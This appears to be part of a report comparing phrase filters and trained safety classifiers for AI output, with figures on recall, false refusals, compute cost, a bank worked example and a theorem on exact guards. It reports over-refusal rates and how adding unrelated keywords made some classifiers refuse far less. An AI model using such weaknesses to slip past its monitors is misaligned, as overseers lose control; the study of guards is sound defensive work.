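|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| List alone | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| List, then classifier | 30.5% | 57.4% |

Lower scores are better in the middle column. The list alone did about as well there as the list and classifier together. Adding the classifier kept more harmless text, and the model trained with it did better on general knowledge. More than half of that gain comes from one of the four general tests, though, so it may be partly luck.

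The list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58% on a test set of mostly scientific papers and their rewritten versions. With web pages added, recall stayed at 98% and precision fell to 44%. But the added pages all came from documents the list had already flagged, so it couldn't miss any of them, and its recall on ordinary web pages is unknown. Its precision there is probably much lower than 44%, because a language model labelled only 1,027 of the 7,664 added pages (13%) as containing the prohibited knowledge. Many of the listed terms, such as "bioinformatics" and "memory b cells", are common in harmless biology.

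O'Brien and colleagues show how much the classifier's threshold matters, though they don't report its precision or recall. In the last phase of training, the list flagged 9.4% of documents. The classifier removed about 5% of all documents with a threshold of 0.0105, and 2% with a threshold of 0.5. If its scores were calibrated, 0.0105 would be the right threshold for someone who thought a miss 94 times as bad as a wrongful removal. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, but they didn't derive the threshold by weighing the two errors this way. Chen and colleagues set their threshold at 0.939, which can't be compared with 0.0105 because the two classifiers have different scales.

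### False refusals and cost in live chat

The classifiers that Anthropic built to guard Claude against questions about weapons provide better evidence about live use. Sharma and colleagues found that their system raised the share of refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a newer system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial. Per 100,000 exchanges, that is 50 flags, compared with 380 extra refusals for the older system.

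Neither rate shows how many of the refusals were mistakes, but most probably were, since few people ask about such weapons. Both rates are far below the 2% of permitted messages on which the bank's filter fires. However, the comparison is biased against the filter, because the bank's customers often ask about investment returns, while most conversations with Claude have nothing to do with nerve gas.

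Cunningham and colleagues say their system uses one-fortieth as much compute as a baseline. The baseline was another of their classifiers, which read each reply together with its prompt and used about 50% more compute than the older design. The new system therefore uses about 1/27 as much compute as the older design. If the older design added 23.7% to compute use, the new one would add a little under 1%.

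Part of the saving in compute comes from checking in two stages. The first classifier reads everything and passes anything suspicious to a better one. In an intermediate version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic. It still accounted for about 77% of the total compute because it read everything. The final version replaces it with a probe, a small calculation on numbers that the guarded model has already produced while writing its reply. An operator who rents a model from a vendor usually can't do this because a probe, unlike a phrase filter, needs access to the model's internals.

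### Detectors that react to single words

A semantic criterion is supposed to respond to meaning, but it can also learn to respond to particular words. Rzepka and colleagues tested this by putting export-control terms, chosen at random, in front of questions that had nothing to do with export control. The questions still asked for the same thing, so the filter should have kept refusing them. The researchers tried five embedding models with two methods, the average described above and a trained classifier. In nine of the ten combinations, the filter refused fewer questions with five added terms than with one. Three of the results, on 336 questions, were:

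| Embedding model | Method | Refused with one term | Refused with five terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | Classifier | 98% | 51% |
| multilingual-e5-large | Average | 55% | 9% |
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | Average | 99% | 100% |

The high score in the last row comes from a test that counted only refusals of off-topic questions, so a filter that refused everything would have scored 100%. A test of whether the filters worked across languages has the same weakness. Several filters trained only on Japanese examples refused all 34 off-topic questions in English. One of them used an embedding model made only for Japanese, so it may have refused the questions because they were in English.

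Single words can also cause false positives, which may explain some of the 24 harmless XSTest prompts that the Jev filter blocked. Anthropic found that one of its safety classifiers flagged harmless discussions of current events. A second system that processed several flagged conversations together identified them as harmless, which suggests the classifier lacked context.

*LLMSymGuard* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2025) shows how a learned signal can depend on an irrelevant word. Aswal and Hudelot looked for patterns in a small language model's internal activity that indicated harmful prompts. One pattern responded most strongly to the word "here", because all their training prompts began with the same sentence, which contained it. They sorted 339 of the 473 active patterns into a "junk" group that responded mainly to such boilerplate or to punctuation. This kind of fault can stay hidden in a classifier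 until someone tests for it, whereas a person reading a blocklist would immediately notice the entry "here".

### Combining the two

An operator can let either filter block a reply, or use the phrase filter to select the replies that a classifier checks. Suppose the bank's classifier catches 80% of promises and wrongly flags 0.5% of permitted replies, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the phrase filter's. For the same 100,000 messages, 500 of them promises, the results would be:

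| Arrangement | Promises caught | Wrongful blocks | Replies the classifier reads | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4,500 |
| Phrase filter alone | 300 | 1,990 | 0 | 3,790 |
| Classifier alone | 400 | 498 | 100,000 | 1,398 |
| Either may block | 460 | 2,478 | 97,710 | 2,838 |
| Phrase filter selects | 240 | 10 | 2,290 | 2,350 |

The last column counts each wrongful block as 1 and each missed promise as 9, and leaves out the price of computing.

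Blocking whatever either filter flags catches the most promises but also causes the most false alarms, and false alarms increase with the number of detectors. Aswal and Hudelot tried a rule that blocked a prompt if any of 134 patterns was active. It caught 93% of 250 harmful prompts but also blocked 91% of 250 harmless ones. A rule that required all 134 patterns caught nothing. The best compromise required at least eight patterns to be active on the same word or part of a word. It caught 79% of the harmful prompts and blocked 22% of the harmless ones.

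When the phrase filter selects, almost all the false alarms disappear, but so do many of the catches. The classifier never sees a promise that contains no listed phrase. If *r* is the phrase filter's recall and *c* is the share of the selected promises that the classifier catches, then

combined recall = *r* × *c* ≤ *r*

Here it is 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%. Even a perfect classifier couldn't raise it above 60%.

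A list that selects texts for a classifier should therefore be much broader than a list that blocks. O'Brien and colleagues could tolerate low precision because the classifier cleared many of the documents their list had flagged. The bank could list single words such as "lose", "guarantee", "safe" and "grow". If this list matched 95% of promises and 20% of permitted replies, the classifier would process 20,375 replies, catch 380 promises and wrongly block about 100 permitted replies. The total cost would be about 1,180, lower than for the classifier alone, and the classifier would process only about a fifth as many replies.

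That result depends on the classifier's false alarms being spread evenly over all replies. They are more likely to involve replies about losing or growing money, which the broad list selects. If all 498 did, the total cost would be 1,578, slightly higher than for the classifier alone, but using both would still be much cheaper to run.

### Whether a perfect filter is possible

Better classifiers will make fewer mistakes, but for some policies no program can avoid mistakes altogether. In a preprint, Amer and colleagues explain when this is the case. They call a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. A policy is a set of forbidden strings, and it is decidable if some program can correctly determine, in finite time, whether any given string is in the set.

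Their theorem concerns a model that can produce any finite string. An exact guard for such a model exists if and only if the policy is decidable. The proof has two halves:

1. If the policy is decidable, the program that decides it can serve as the guard.
2. If an exact guard exists, it can decide the policy. Given any string, try every combination of prompt and random choices in a fixed order until the model produces that string. The search must end, because the model can produce anything. Then give the string and its prompt to the guard, whose answer shows whether the string is forbidden.

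If the policy is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, a programmer could add a table of corrections, and the corrected guard would decide the policy after all.

An automaton can decide whether a reply contains a banned phrase by reading each character once, so a phrase filter can enforce its own list exactly. The bank's filter perfectly enforces the rule "no reply may contain 'guaranteed return' or 'risk-free'", but it does not perfectly enforce the policy behind that rule.

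Some policies about truth are undecidable. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no program can sort every statement of arithmetic with addition and multiplication into true and false. Policies about effects can also be undecidable, such as a rule against programs that delete a customer's files. For any program *M*, someone could write a new program that runs *M* without touching the files and then deletes them if *M* finishes. The new program breaks the rule exactly when *M* finishes, so an exact guard could determine whether any given program finishes. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve.

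The theorem doesn't determine whether the bank's policy is decidable, because "promising gains" isn't a definite set of strings until someone specifies it. It also doesn't strictly apply to a model with a maximum reply length. Such a model has finitely many possible outputs, so an exact guard exists in principle, though it might have to be an enormous lookup table.

The theorem also doesn't set an error rate in practice. For any pattern of use, a finite collection of strings covers all but a tiny share of the model's output. A guard could pass the permitted strings in that collection and block everything else. It would never let a forbidden output through and would rarely block a permitted one. Amer and colleagues prove that such a guard exists for every policy, but they don't prove that anyone can find it.

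A low average error rate is less reassuring when people attack the filter. If one user in 1,000 is an attacker, half the attacks succeed and each success costs $1,000, the average loss is at least 0.001 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $0.50 per use, however well the filter works for everyone else.

Amer and colleagues also describe a case where exact control is possible without judging text. If the violation is an action the system can observe and stop, such as a money transfer, a check at the moment of the action can block exactly the prohibited ones. The operator doesn't have to predict from the agent's text what it will do. This would help a bank whose agent moves money, but not one that wants to prevent false promises. A false promise does harm when the customer reads it, so the bank has to judge the reply before sending it.
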